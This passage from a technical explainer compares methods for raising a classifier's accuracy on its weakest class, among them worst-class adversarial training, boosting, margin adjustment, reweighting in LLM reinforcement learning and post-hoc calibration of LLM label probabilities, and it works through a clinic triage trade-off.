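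A developer can instead measure the class errors on held-out examples, which shows the true gap and makes the weights change. But the weights multiply the training losses, so if those losses are close to zero, even the right weights have almost no effect. The developer therefore also has to keep the model from fitting the training data completely, by stopping early or penalizing large parameters. Sagawa and colleagues combined their worst-group training with strong regularization of this kind for the same reason.

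Examples used to set the weights are part of the training, so they can't also be used for the final test. The developer needs one held-out set for setting the weights and deciding when to stop training, and another for the test. Having to split the examples this way may be the biggest obstacle for a clinic with only a few dozen labelled emergencies.

This problem affects adversarial training less, because the attack alters the images again in each epoch and the model rarely classifies them all correctly. This may be partly why so much of the research on worst-class training concerns models under adversarial attack.

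### Training to a limit

The algorithm of Saito and colleagues checks only whether each class's training error is below a limit, 1 − θ. With θ = 0.8 the limit is 20%, so in the tumour example only malignant tumours fail the check, and the algorithm does not adjust the training to reduce error on the other two classes.

The algorithm is a form of boosting, which combines several models into one. In each round, it trains a network under the current class weights, checks which classes miss the limit and adjusts the weights for the next round. The final answer is the class that receives the most votes from the networks. The vote can meet a limit that none of the networks meets alone. Suppose three networks each get one class completely wrong and the other two completely right, and each fails on a different class. On any image, two of the three vote for the right answer, so the combined error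 is zero.

The algorithm counts errors directly because the usual training loss can point to the wrong class. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, is −log of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. In this made-up example, correct answers have a loss of 0.1:

| Class | Error | Loss on each wrong answer | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5 | 0.59 |
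| B | 30% | 1 | 0.37 |

A method that follows the loss would add weight to A, although the model makes three times as many errors on B.

Saito and colleagues prove that after enough rounds the training error of every class is below the limit θ. Like other boosting guarantees, this assumes that the network in each round reaches a minimum standard under the current weights. Some limits can't be reached with a given dataset and type of network, so the developer has to choose θ carefully.

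They also bound the worst-class error on new data. This bound depends on the number of training examples in the hardest or the smallest class, not on the ratio between the largest and smallest classes. For example, with 500 images of malignant tumours, the bound is the same whether there are 500 healthy scans or 50,000. Li and Liu's bound for models under attack leads to a similar conclusion. With K classes, its sampling term is √K times as large as the one for the average error, because each class has only 1/K of the data. That is about 3 times as large with ten classes and 10 times with 100.

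In experiments, the boosting algorithm lowered worst-class test error on both balanced and imbalanced data. Its disadvantage is that several networks have to process every input, which is manageable for a small image classifier but requires a lot of compute for a large language model.

### Three methods tested under attack

Worst-class adversarial training (WAT) applies the Hedge update once per epoch to losses on a held-out set. It adds the average loss over all classes as an extra "class 0", which can gain weight like any other class, so the average never drops out of the objective completely.

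Li and Liu bound the lowest held-out loss that each class reaches in any epoch of WAT. These epochs can differ between classes, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any single model does well on every class. For example, class A could have a loss of 0.1 in one epoch and 0.5 in the next, while class B has the reverse. Each class reaches a loss of 0.1, but neither epoch's model does well on both.

Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, replace the step-by-step contest with a formula. Their method, CODAT, allows only weights within a distance d of equal weights, where the distance is Σ (w(k) − 1/K)² × K. If M is the mean of the class losses and V their variance, the worst weights within that distance are:

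w(k) = (1/K) × (1 + √(d/V) × (R(k) − M))

The weighted loss is then M + √(d × V), and the model trains on it directly. For errors of 10%, 10% and 40%, M is 20% and V is 0.02. With d = 0.5, the weights are 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67, and the weighted loss is 20% + 10% = 30%. With d = 2, malignant tumours get all the weight, so the weighted loss equals their 40% error. Zhi and colleagues typically used values of d below 1.

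The formula can go wrong when one class has a much lower error than the rest. With d = 0.6, errors of 0%, 30% and 30% give an objective of 31%, while errors of 30% on all three classes give a lower objective of 30%, even though the second model is worse on one class and better on none. This happens because the formula gives the low-error class a slightly negative weight, which is impossible in a real mix of classes.

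CODAT also calculates each class's loss from one batch of 128 images at a time. That is about 13 images per class with ten classes, but with 100 classes, a random batch has no images from about 28 of them.

This table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a demanding combination of several attacks.

| Source | Attack | Comparison | Worst-class accuracy | Average accuracy |
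|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Liu | AutoAttack | TRADES → WAT | 21.7% → 30.1% | 48.6% → 46.0% |
| Pethick and colleagues | 20-step attack | Plain adversarial training → CFOL | 23.5% → 32.0% | 51.4% → 50.1% |
| Zhi and colleagues | AutoAttack | Plain adversarial training → CODAT | 18.8% → 32.3% | 47.0% → 46.6% |
| Zhi and colleagues | AutoAttack | Plain adversarial training → WAT | 18.8% → 30.9% | 47.0% → 46.8% |
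| Zhi and colleagues | AutoAttack | Plain adversarial training → CFOL | 18.8% → 22.1% | 47.0% → 43.0% |
| Zhi and colleagues | AutoAttack | Plain adversarial training → TRADES | 18.8% → 24.5% | 47.0% → 49.5% |

How much average accuracy a method loses by improving the worst class depends on the baseline. CODAT seems to lose almost none compared with plain adversarial training, but TRADES beats plain adversarial training on both average and worst-class accuracy without targeting the weakest class. Compared with TRADES, CODAT gains 8 points on the worst class and loses 3 on average.

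CFOL did much worse when Zhi and colleagues tested it than in the original paper by Pethick and colleagues. Part of the difference comes from the stronger attack, since Pethick and colleagues also found lower accuracy under AutoAttack, where CFOL raised worst-class accuracy from 12.6% to 20.7%. But that gain of 8 points is still larger than the 3 points in the later test. Zhi and colleagues trained for 100 epochs instead of 200, which may explain some of the rest.

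Chance in training may affect worst-class accuracy more than the sampling of test images does. When Pethick and colleagues ran CFOL three times, worst-class accuracy averaged 30.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so sampling error would account for a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. CODAT's lead of 1.4 points over WAT is too small to show which is better.

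Both WAT and CFOL let the developer trade average accuracy against worst-class accuracy. Raising WAT's step size from 0.05 to 0.1 and then to 0.5 changed worst-class accuracy from 28.1% to 30.1% and 31.1%, and average accuracy from 47.1% to 46.0% and 44.0%. The second increase added only 1 more point to worst-class accuracy and lowered average accuracy by 2. The equivalent setting in CFOL is the share of examples drawn evenly. When that share was 90% instead of 50%, worst-class accuracy averaged 27.2%, and average accuracy was 51.1%, almost the same as for plain adversarial training.

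Weighting individual examples by difficulty helped far less than weighting classes. In Pethick and colleagues' test, an example-weighting method reached only 23.7% accuracy on the worst class. Such a method has to learn 50,000 weights instead of ten, and many of the hardest images belong to classes that already have high accuracy.

The effect on unaltered images is less consistent. In Li and Liu's test, WAT raised worst-class accuracy on them from 64.6% to 69.5%, while average accuracy fell by 1 point. CODAT raised worst-class accuracy by 1 point and lowered average accuracy by 3. On CIFAR-100, the paper that introduced CFOL reported that it raised worst-class accuracy from 6% to 25% with almost no change in the average. In Zhi and colleagues' test, however, CFOL and plain adversarial training both reached 20% on the worst class.

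Some papers combine the changes in worst-class and average accuracy into a single score, which can mislead. Li and Liu subtract the relative loss in average accuracy from the relative gain in worst-class accuracy. In one CIFAR-100 test, an earlier method raised worst-class accuracy from 1% to 2%, or one more image out of 100, while average accuracy fell from 24.9% to 22.4%. That method scored 0.90, while WAT scored only 0.33 on CIFAR-10, where it got 84 more images right in the worst class. Zhi and colleagues' score is e raised to the power of the same difference, so it ranks methods in the same order.

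### Wider margins for varied classes

MR², a method from Zhu and colleagues, adjusts each class's margin instead of its weight. The margin is how far the correct class's score must exceed the others, and MR² makes it wider for classes whose image vectors are more scattered. Zhu and colleagues derive a bound on the error that grows with the sum of a(k) / γ(k)² over the classes, where γ(k) is the margin for class k and a(k) is the mean squared length of its image vectors. This mean squared length equals the squared length of the vectors' mean plus their spread around it.

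Wider margins lower this sum but make the training loss harder to reduce, so Zhu and colleagues fix the average margin and choose each class's margin to minimize the sum. The sum is smallest when 2a(k) / γ(k)³ is the same for every class, which makes each margin proportional to the cube root of a(k). If three classes have a(k) values of 1, 1 and 8 and the average margin is 2, the margins are 1.5, 1.5 and 3.

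In training, MR² divides the model's scores by the margin of the true class. With two classes the loss is:

loss = log(1 + exp(−lead / γ(k)))

The lead is the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. A lead of 3 gives a loss of 0.13 when the margin is 1.5 and 0.31 when the margin is 3. Widening the lead can therefore reduce the loss more on the scattered class, even if all the training answers are already right. A further penalty pulls vectors closer together when they represent images of the same class but lie unusually far apart.

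How the margins are divided among classes matters more than their size. On CIFAR-100, a small network had an average accuracy of 56.7% on the weakest third of the classes. Giving every class the same margin left this almost unchanged at 56.5%, while setting margins by class raised it to 60.4%. With the added penalty it reached 61.9%, and overall accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also trained two versions of CLIP further on ImageNet, with and without MR²:

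| CLIP version | All classes | Strongest third | Middle third | Weakest third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 75.6% → 77.1% | 91.4% → 91.7% | 78.4% → 79.9% | 57.0% → 59.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% → 76.9% | 91.1% → 91.5% | 78.3% → 79.7% | 56.4% → 59.6% |

No third of the classes lost accuracy, so MR² is more attractive than the weighting methods when the average matters too. But the weakest third contains more than 300 classes, so its mean could rise by 3 points without any improvement in the worst class.

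The argument from scattered vectors is also weaker for CLIP than for other models. CLIP scales all its vectors to length 1, so a(k) is 1 for every class and all the margins would be equal. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by measuring length with cubes of the coordinates instead of squares. That measure depends on whether a vector's values are concentrated in a few coordinates, which is not the same as how much the images of a class vary. This part of the theory therefore doesn't fully explain why the method works on CLIP.

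Other methods did less for the weakest third in the same ResNet-50 test. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training raised its accuracy from 56.4% to 57.2%. Two methods that give extra weight to hard examples lowered it, to 55.2% and 55.7%.

Jin et al. (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, prove that worst-class error under attack depends partly on the spectral norm of the confusion matrix, a measure of the matrix's overall size. They add a penalty on that norm to the training loss and report better worst-class accuracy under attack. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on ordinary images, the same penalty raised accuracy on the weakest third by only 0.2 points, so a method that helps under attack may do little otherwise.

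### Language models

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply a similar contest to language models that learn to solve maths problems. The model answers each question several times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

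advantage = (reward − mean reward for the question) / standard deviation of the rewards

Panaganti and colleagues group questions by how often the model solves them and keep a running average of each group's loss. They then multiply the advantages in each group by a weight that grows exponentially with that average.

They tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems, in what they call a toy study. In the worst group, the model solved 33.9% of questions at the first attempt with standard training and 39.6% with their method. An existing worst-group method reached 37.7%, but its weights became concentrated on about 12 groups, compared with about 24 for theirs. The running average probably helps because it smooths out noisy measurements.

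Overall performance also improved in the main experiments. For a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the share of questions with at least one correct answer in eight attempts rose from 56.3% to 63.7%. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be somewhat too high.

This work groups questions rather than answers. Each maths problem has its own solution, so there is no fixed list of answers and no worst class. The results show that weights can shift a language model's training towards what it does badly, but they don't show that performance on a neglected label such as "emergency-referral" would improve.

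A developer could use the same method with one group per class, but it would fail on the classes the model gets wrong most often. If a triage model never answers "emergency-referral", all its answers to an emergency message are wrong and earn the same reward. Every advantage is then zero, so multiplying it has no effect. If the model gives four answers per message and each has a 5% chance of being right, all four are wrong for 0.95⁴ = 81% of emergency messages. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled messages doesn't have this problem, because its loss is largest when the right label is least likely.

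Most of the evidence for worst-class training comes from small image classifiers with 10 or 100 classes, and several of its conditions may not hold for a language model. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while a clinic may have only 200 examples of emergencies. A model with billions of parameters can memorize those 200 in a few epochs, after which the class weights have almost no effect. The class may also be weak for a different reason. Cats are hard to classify under adversarial attack because of their appearance, whereas a language model may miss a class mainly because it is biased toward another label, which the developer can often correct much more easily after training.

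A developer who fine-tunes a language model for triage should compare minimax training with ordinary fine-tuning on the same number of examples from each class, and run each method several times. If ordinary fine-tuning does as well on the weakest class, minimax training's adaptive weights aren't worth the extra held-out data and tuning.

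## Can the weakest class be improved without retraining?

The weakest class can often be improved without retraining if the model's scores already separate it from the others but the model is biased towards another answer. A post-hoc correction changes the output scores or the prompt, but not the model's parameters. It can't recover a class that the scores don't distinguish. One such correction raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on technology articles from 19% to 84%.

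### One weight per class

The simplest correction multiplies each class probability by a class weight and takes the largest result:

corrected answer = the class i with the largest w(i) × p(i)

Suppose a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.42 and 0.08, and the developer multiplies the second by a weight of 1.65 and leaves the others unchanged. The second rises to 0.69, so the answer changes from the first class to the second. Any weight above 0.50/0.42, or about 1.19, would have the same effect. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the answer would stay the same, because 0.08 × 1.65 is only 0.13.

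A weight of 1.65 would cancel a bias of 0.5 against the second class. But the weight shifts every close decision between the two classes toward the second, including those where the first class was right. The developer therefore needs weights that gain more on the weak class than they lose elsewhere.

### Calibration without labelled examples

The easiest way to set the weights is to calibrate with an empty input. This method divides each label's probability by its baseline, the probability the label gets when a placeholder replaces the text.

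This fails badly when labels have several tokens and the developer uses the plain product of their probabilities. Here is a made-up example with an article about a football match:

| Label | Probability with placeholder | Probability with article | Ratio | Ratio after length correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports (1 token) | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 | 8 |
| A label with 4 tokens | 0.000001 | 0.00001 | 10 | 1.8 |

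The model gives "Sports" 40,000 times the probability of the long label, but the long label scores higher after calibration because its baseline is so small. Taking the fourth root of the long label's probabilities before dividing restores the right answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found the same collapse in practice. With Llama 3.1 8B, calibrating the plain products lowered macro-F1 from 37.8% to 0.1% on the 77 kinds of bank message and from 83.4% to 1.0% on DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes. With the length correction, calibration raised the DBpedia score to 92.5%.

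Even the corrected version can make results worse, as it did on AG News. On SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, it lowered the larger 70B model's macro-F1 from 48.0% to 37.8%. In general, the more examples the prompt contained, the less the calibration changed the probabilities. These results are all macro-F1 scores, so they don't show how much the weakest class gained.

Another label-free approach, batch calibration, averages the model's probabilities over a batch of real inputs, treats the average as the model's bias, and divides by it. This method can't distinguish a class the model favours from one that is common. In a clinic where 58% of messages need only self-care, even an unbiased model gives self-care a high average probability, so batch calibration penalizes the class for being common. In Lin and You's comparison, weights learned from labelled examples did better than batch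 calibration on accuracy and on COBias, the average gap between class accuracies.

### Learning the weights from labelled examples

Lin and You's method, DNIP (Debiasing as Nonlinear Integer Programming), runs the model once on a labelled set, stores the class probabilities and searches for the weights that work best on them. Each weight comes from a fixed scale, typically 1/30, 2/30 and so on up to 1. The search minimizes:

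error rate + β × COBias − τ × Σ PMI(i), summed over all classes i

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. For one class it works out as:

PMI(i) = log(precision of class i / share of examples in class i)

The last term therefore rewards precision, which makes the search less likely to raise a class's accuracy by choosing that class too often. The constants β and τ weight the second and third terms.

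With β = 2.7 and τ = 0.2, values used in some of the experiments, the objective for Llama-2-13B's news results falls from 0.44 to −0.70 after the correction. The drop in COBias accounts for 0.94 of the 1.14 decrease, so at these settings the method mainly reduces differences in accuracy between classes.

Ordinary gradient methods can't minimize this objective, because a small change in a weight either leaves an answer as it was or flips it completely. Trying every combination is possible for four classes (30⁴ = 810,000) but not for 14 (about 5 × 10²⁰). DNIP uses simulated annealing instead:

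1. Start with random weights.
2. Change the weight of one random class and recalculate the objective.
3. Keep the change if the objective falls. If it rises by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T).
4. Repeat many times, then multiply the "temperature" T by 0.95 and continue until T is very small.

The search has a 37% chance of accepting a change that makes the objective 0.05 worse when T is 0.05, and almost no chance when T is 0.005. Accepting worse changes early in the search lets the method move away from weights that are better than their neighbours but not the best overall. The search took between 3 and 43 minutes on an ordinary processor, with no further calls to the language model.

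Lin and You tested DNIP on seven tasks: news topics, DBpedia categories, sentiment, question types, whether one sentence follows from another, drug interactions, and biomedical questions. The prompt contained one worked example, and they averaged the results over three choices of that example.

| Model | Average accuracy | COBias |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 38.8% → 54.4% | 50.3 → 18.9 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 56.8% → 68.5% | 37.2 → 14.5 points |
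| Llama-2-13B | 59.4% → 69.2% | 40.5 → 14.3 points |

Across the three models, COBias fell by 27 points, or 63% of its original value, and accuracy rose by 12 points, or 24%. All three are old, and the gains may be smaller on newer models with less bias.

For news, the correction reduced the number of technology articles labelled Business from 822 to 138. But accuracy on Business fell from 97% to 85%, because the number of business articles labelled Tech rose from 8 to 130. On DBpedia, Llama-2-13B's accuracy on the weakest class, natural places, rose from 44% to 89%. Accuracy also rose, from 78% to 87%, on means of transport, the class that most of the misclassified natural places had been assigned to.

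Lin and You report that DNIP gives a fair improvement with only ten labelled examples and lowers COBias further with several thousand.

### Corrections that vary with the probability

A class weight multiplies a class's probability by the same factor whether that probability is 0.30 or 0.45. FuRud, a successor to DNIP, instead passes each class's probability through a triangular function, which rises from 0 at a to 1 at b and falls back to 0 at c. With a = 0, b = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the function turns 0.30 into 1 and 0.45 into 0.25.

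Suppose a model gives a technology article 0.60 for Business and 0.30 for Tech, and gives a business article 0.50 and 0.45. A weight on Tech large enough to correct the first article would mislabel the second. The triangular function, applied to Tech alone, gets both right. But it also makes an article with more probability on Tech less likely to get that label. This is hard to justify, and the rule could easily fit chance patterns in the labelled set.

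Lin, Wang and You (2025), in *Ensemble Debiasing Across Class and Sample Levels for Fairer Prompting Accuracy*, combine the two approaches. Their method, DCS, chooses one of 30 weights or 19 triangular functions for each class, with the same objective and search as DNIP. These are the averages for Llama-2-13B over the same seven tasks:

| Correction | Accuracy, one worked example | COBias | Accuracy, one worked example per class | COBias |
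|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 40.5 | 61.9% | 25.6 |
| DNIP | 69.2% | 14.3 | 70.7% | 7.5 |
| FuRud | 67.2% | 15.1 | 73.6% | 16.2 |
| DCS | 72.2% | 15.0 | 74.7% | 13.0 |

DCS has the highest accuracy, and DNIP has the lowest COBias. The extra flexibility of DCS therefore seems to improve average accuracy more than the balance between classes.

The drug interaction task has the most detailed results for weak classes. Each example is a pair of drugs in a text, and the five classes are "no interaction" and four kinds of interaction. These are the class accuracies of Llama-2-13B before and after DCS, for three different worked examples in the prompt:

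| Run | Class accuracies before | Class accuracies after | Worst class | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 / 2 | 33 / 38 / 32 / 29 / 32 | 0% → 29% | 20% → 33% |
| 2 | 0 / 91 / 0 / 18 / 40 | 62 / 31 / 33 / 42 / 31 | 0% → 31% | 30% → 40% |
| 3 | 0 / 1 / 84 / 55 / 89 | 81 / 13 / 9 / 6 / 12 | 0% → 6% | 46% → 24% |

In the third run, the correction made the model much better at recognizing pairs that don't interact, but the model then got at least 87% of each kind of real interaction wrong. Balanced accuracy fell by almost half, to just above the 20% expected from guessing, even though COBias fell from 52 to 31 points and both average and worst-class accuracy rose. A developer who looked only at those last three measures would have counted the run as a success.

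An objective without the COBias term does worse still on this task. When Lin and colleagues minimized the error rate alone, average accuracy reached 82% instead of 53%, but COBias was 39.8 points. A model that always answers "no interaction" has 100% accuracy on one class and 0% on the other four, which gives a COBias of exactly 40, so the corrected model was apparently giving that answer almost always.

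### Minimizing inequality alone

*Discovering the Hidden Role of Gini Index In Prompt-based Classification* uses the same search and the same kinds of correction, but the objective is only the Gini index of the class accuracies. For images it uses class weights without the triangular functions. The study covers three cases:

| Task and model | Gini index | Lowest class accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
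|---|---|---|---|
| News, 4 classes, Llama-2-13B | 0.21 → 0.03 | 19% → 85% | 75% → 88% |
| Drug interactions, 5 classes, Llama-2-70B | 0.67 → 0.14 | 0% → 27% | 23% → 37% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 image classes, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.18 → 0.07 | 0% → 27% | 67% → 69% |

The classes within each of the news and image tasks are about equally common, so average accuracy on these tasks is about the same as balanced accuracy. The image result is the most encouraging of the three, because accuracy on a class that CLIP had never recognized rose to 27% while the average over all 100 classes also rose slightly. CLIP's scores must have contained information about that class that its ordinary decision rule did not use.

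Replacing the Gini index with COBias as the target made almost no difference on news. Accuracy on technology articles fell from 85% to 84%, and balanced accuracy stayed at 88%.

For drug interactions, the choice of objective mattered more. DCS and the Gini method started from the same class accuracies of Llama-2-70B:

| Correction | No interaction | Effect | Mechanism | Advice | Unspecified interaction | Balanced accuracy |
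|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 87% | 3% | 4% | 20% | 23% |
| DCS | 70% | 34% | 20% | 19% | 48% | 38% |
| Gini | 30% | 45% | 32% | 27% | 52% | 37% |

The Gini method is 8 points better than DCS on the worst class, but its average accuracy must be much lower. Because about 83% of the drug pairs have no interaction, average accuracy works out to 30–34% for the Gini method and 61–66% for DCS. Neither method would be safe for warning patients about drug combinations.

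An objective that contains only the Gini index does not directly reward high accuracy, although balanced accuracy rose in all three cases here. Simulated annealing needs only a score for each set of weights, so a developer could instead use the lowest class accuracy, with a penalty whenever average accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

### Weighting captions for each class

CLIP-type models offer another place to intervene, because the developer can change how several captions combine into a score. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *CARPRT*, note that "an aerial view of" suits an airport but not an apple, yet earlier methods gave each caption template the same weight for every class. CARPRT sets the weights separately for each class, using unlabelled images:

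1. Calculate the similarity s(j, i, c) between every image j and the caption that template i gives for class c.
2. For each template, assign every image to the class with the highest similarity.
3. For each template and class, average the similarities over the images that the template assigned to that class.
4. Turn these averages into weights that add up to 1 over the templates of each class, with more weight on higher averages.

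A class's score is then the weighted sum of its similarities over all templates. For "dalmatian", templates that mention pets got about three times the average weight, and "an aerial view of" got almost none.

With 247 templates and the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, mean accuracy over 11 datasets was 64.3% with equal weights, 65.1% with one weight per template and 67.5% with CARPRT. Accuracy rose most on pet breeds, from 79.5% to 89.1%, and by only 1 point on ImageNet, from 67.6% to 68.6%. The weights calculated on ImageNet, reused unchanged, also raised accuracy on four altered versions of it by 0.4 to 2.6 points over equal weights.

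These are average accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether the weakest classes improved. Dong and colleagues compared five kinds of flower separately, but they used the true labels to set the weights for that comparison.

The method will also probably do little for a class at 0% accuracy. If no template assigns any image to the class, step 3 has nothing to average. If the few images assigned to it show something else, the weights will favour captions that suit the wrong images. The 2023 caption repair by Shao and colleagues had the same weakness. For such classes, using a few dozen labelled images and a weight on the class score, as in the CIFAR-100 experiment, would probably work better.

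### What a correction needs

DNIP, DCS and the Gini method all need a probability for every class. Commercial providers may return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, with a limit of 20 in the interfaces described by Lin and You and by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Twenty tokens are too few for 77 bank labels but often enough for four triage codes. A missing label can't be more likely than the twentieth token, so the developer can sometimes rule it out. For example, if that token has a probability of 0.001 and the missing class has a weight of 30 while the others have a weight of 1, the missing class has a weighted score of at most 0.03 and can be ruled out if another class scores higher.

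The labelled set must also contain enough examples of the weak class. With only five emergency messages, the measured accuracy for that class changes in steps of 20 points, so one unusual message may determine the weight. The final test needs separate examples, as it does after training with class weights, especially when there are 100 weights rather than four.

Weights learned for one prompt may be wrong for another. In the three drug interaction runs, changing the worked example shifted the model's preference from "mechanism" to "effect" and then to several kinds of interaction at once. Weights that reduced the overuse of "mechanism" in the first run would have been useless in the second, where the model almost never answered correctly for the "mechanism" class. After any change to the prompt or the model, the developer has to recheck the weights and usually relearn them.

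A change in class frequencies alone (label shift) is easier to deal with. It leaves the worst-class error unchanged, but weights chosen to maximize average accuracy under the old frequencies may no longer maximize it under the new ones.

Finally, the probabilities have to contain information about the class. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-2-XL had an average accuracy of 55.4% and a COBias of 82.4 points. Assuming the two classes were equally common, it was right on about 97% of one and 14% of the other. DNIP reduced COBias to 7.1 points and average accuracy to 50.8%, so the class accuracies were roughly 54% and 47%. Accuracy on the worst class rose by more than 30 points, but the model was now about as accurate as random guessing.

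### When the provider returns only text

Without probabilities, the developer can't tell a close decision from a clear one. Suppose he has only Llama-2-13B's written labels for the news articles and knows that the model overuses Business. If he relabeled a random 48% of the Business answers as Tech, accuracy on both classes would be 51%. That is better than the worst class's original 19% but far below the 84% that DNIP reached with probabilities, and balanced accuracy would fall from 75% to 71%.

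Repeated sampling can replace some of the missing information. If the model's answers vary from run to run, the developer can ask the same question 20 times and use the share of each answer as a rough probability. Twelve answers of "self-care", seven of "urgent" and one of "emergency" give 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the developer can then apply class weights to these estimates. This takes 20 times as many model calls, and a class with a true probability of 5% will be missing from 36% of such sets of 20 answers, in which case no weight can raise its estimate above zero.

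Alternatively, the developer can ask the model to rate every class from 0 to 100 and multiply each rating by a weight for that class. The ratings don't have to be accurate probabilities, because the labelled examples determine the weights, but a class's rating must be higher, on average, when that class is the right answer.

Asking the model a second question is often the simplest option. After every answer of "self-care", the program could show the model the message again and ask only whether it needs urgent attention. Only messages the model has put in the overused class need the extra call, and the model has fewer options to choose from. The developer should still measure how many correct "self-care" answers the second question overturns.

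When the list of answers is long, the model can write a label in its own words, and a separate text encoder can find the nearest listed one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested this method with similar labelled examples in the prompt. On the bank messages, Llama 3.1 8B reached a macro-F1 of 47.5%, compared with 37.8% from uncorrected probabilities and 59.5% from calibrated ones. Averaged over their eight datasets, the method was slightly worse than uncorrected probabilities (53.4% against 54.2%), so it is mainly useful when the provider doesn't return probabilities.

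## What does protecting the weakest class cost in usefulness?

If a removable bias is holding the weakest class back, correcting it raises average accuracy too. If the classes overlap and the model already makes the best use of its scores, any gain on the weakest class lowers accuracy on another class. When the weakest class is rare, the loss is mostly false alarms. A developer can often reduce this loss by sending doubtful cases to a person, merging classes or asking for more information.

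### The trade-off curve

Return to the two equally common classes whose margins have a mean of 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for class A and 2 for the harder class B. The developer adds a constant s to B's score. Accuracy is then Φ(1 − s) on A and Φ((1 + s)/2) on B:

| s | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 96.0% | 55.0% | 75.5% | 55.0% |
| −0.24 | 89.3% | 64.8% | 77.0% | 64.8% |
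| 0 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 76.6% | 69.1% |
| 0.33 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| 0.75 | 59.9% | 80.9% | 70.4% | 59.9% |

Raising s from −0.75 to −0.24 improves both the average and the weakest class because it removes a bias towards A. Between −0.24 and 0.33, B keeps improving, but A loses more than B gains. Beyond 0.33, A becomes the weakest class, and both the average and the weakest-class figure fall.

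As the setting changes, average and worst-class accuracy rise together until the average peaks at 77.0%. The average then falls while worst-class accuracy continues to rise, peaking at 74.8% before it drops. The only settings worth choosing between are those between the two peaks, where raising either accuracy lowers the other. Researchers call these settings Pareto optimal and the whole range the Pareto frontier.

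The trade-off between average and worst-class accuracy spans a much wider range when the hard class is rare. If B makes up 2% of inputs, the setting with the best average accuracy (98.5%) gets only 30% of B right, and equalizing accuracy across the two classes still gives 74.8% on both.

A better model can outperform weaker ones however they trade overall accuracy for protection of the weakest class. In *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025), repeating the examples of a very rare class in training raised the F-scores of two older word-based methods but lowered their accuracy. Llama-2 had higher F-scores and accuracy than either method, and repeating the examples didn't improve it.

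Nahin, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Performance Ceiling of My Classifier?*, look for ways to improve a classifier through its training data. They estimate how each training example affects the loss on each class. With two classes, an example that harms both should be removed. Two examples that each help one class and harm the other may be useful together. If their effects are (+3, −1) and (−1, +3), giving both more weight produces a net benefit of 2 for each class. No room for improvement remains once every gain on one class brings a matching decline on the other.

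They checked this on two artificial datasets. In one, 70 of 600 examples had wrong labels, and these examples harmed both classes. The other had no wrong labels, but no straight line could separate its two classes, and almost every example that helped one class harmed the other. The model used on this second dataset could only draw straight boundaries, so a more flexible model might still have improved both classes.

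On real images, the gains were more mixed. Nahin and colleagues reweighted the CIFAR-10 training examples for one epoch to help two weak classes, whose accuracy rose from 69.9% to 81.1% and from 66.7% to 74.3%. Average accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy on the weakest class, which they hadn't targeted, fell from 64.7% to 63.2%. On 11 broad ImageNet categories, accuracy on the weakest class rose from 12.9% to 18.6% and the average rose by 2 points, while three other classes lost between 4.7 and 6.5 points. Without reweighting, an epoch of training would have raised the weakest class to 17.0%.

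A developer can catch such losses with a no-harm test, which requires that the new error is no higher than the old one on any class. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) applies this test to groups, such as men and women, instead of classes. It compares other methods with a carefully tuned ordinary model on each of seven image datasets. Training on randomly altered images improved results for both groups on all seven datasets. A method that penalizes the gap between groups never improved results for both, and worsened them for both on five. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training also worsened results for both groups on five datasets, and improved them for both on only one. Some published gains for weak groups, and perhaps for weak classes, may therefore come from comparison with a poorly tuned baseline.

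### A triage example

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, 20 of them urgent, and has two versions of its classifier:

| | Version 60/99 | Version 90/95 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on urgent messages | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy on routine messages | 99% | 95% |
| Urgent messages missed | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 49 |
| Average accuracy | 98.2% | 94.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.5% | 92.5% |
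| Precision of "urgent" | 55% | 27% |

Version 90/95 catches 6 more urgent messages and raises 39 more false alarms. It does less harm in total if a miss costs more than about 6.5 false alarms:

break-even ratio = (routine messages × accuracy lost on them) / (urgent messages × accuracy gained on them) = (980 × 0.04) / (20 × 0.30) = 6.5

If 100 of the 1,000 messages were urgent, the same change would be worthwhile as long as missing an urgent message was more than 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Average accuracy can't determine whether the change is worthwhile, because a classifier that labels every message routine would score 98.0% in the original set while missing every urgent one.

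The lower precision may also lead nurses to stop treating alarms as urgent once they find that nearly three out of four are false. The clinic would then gain less than the test suggests.

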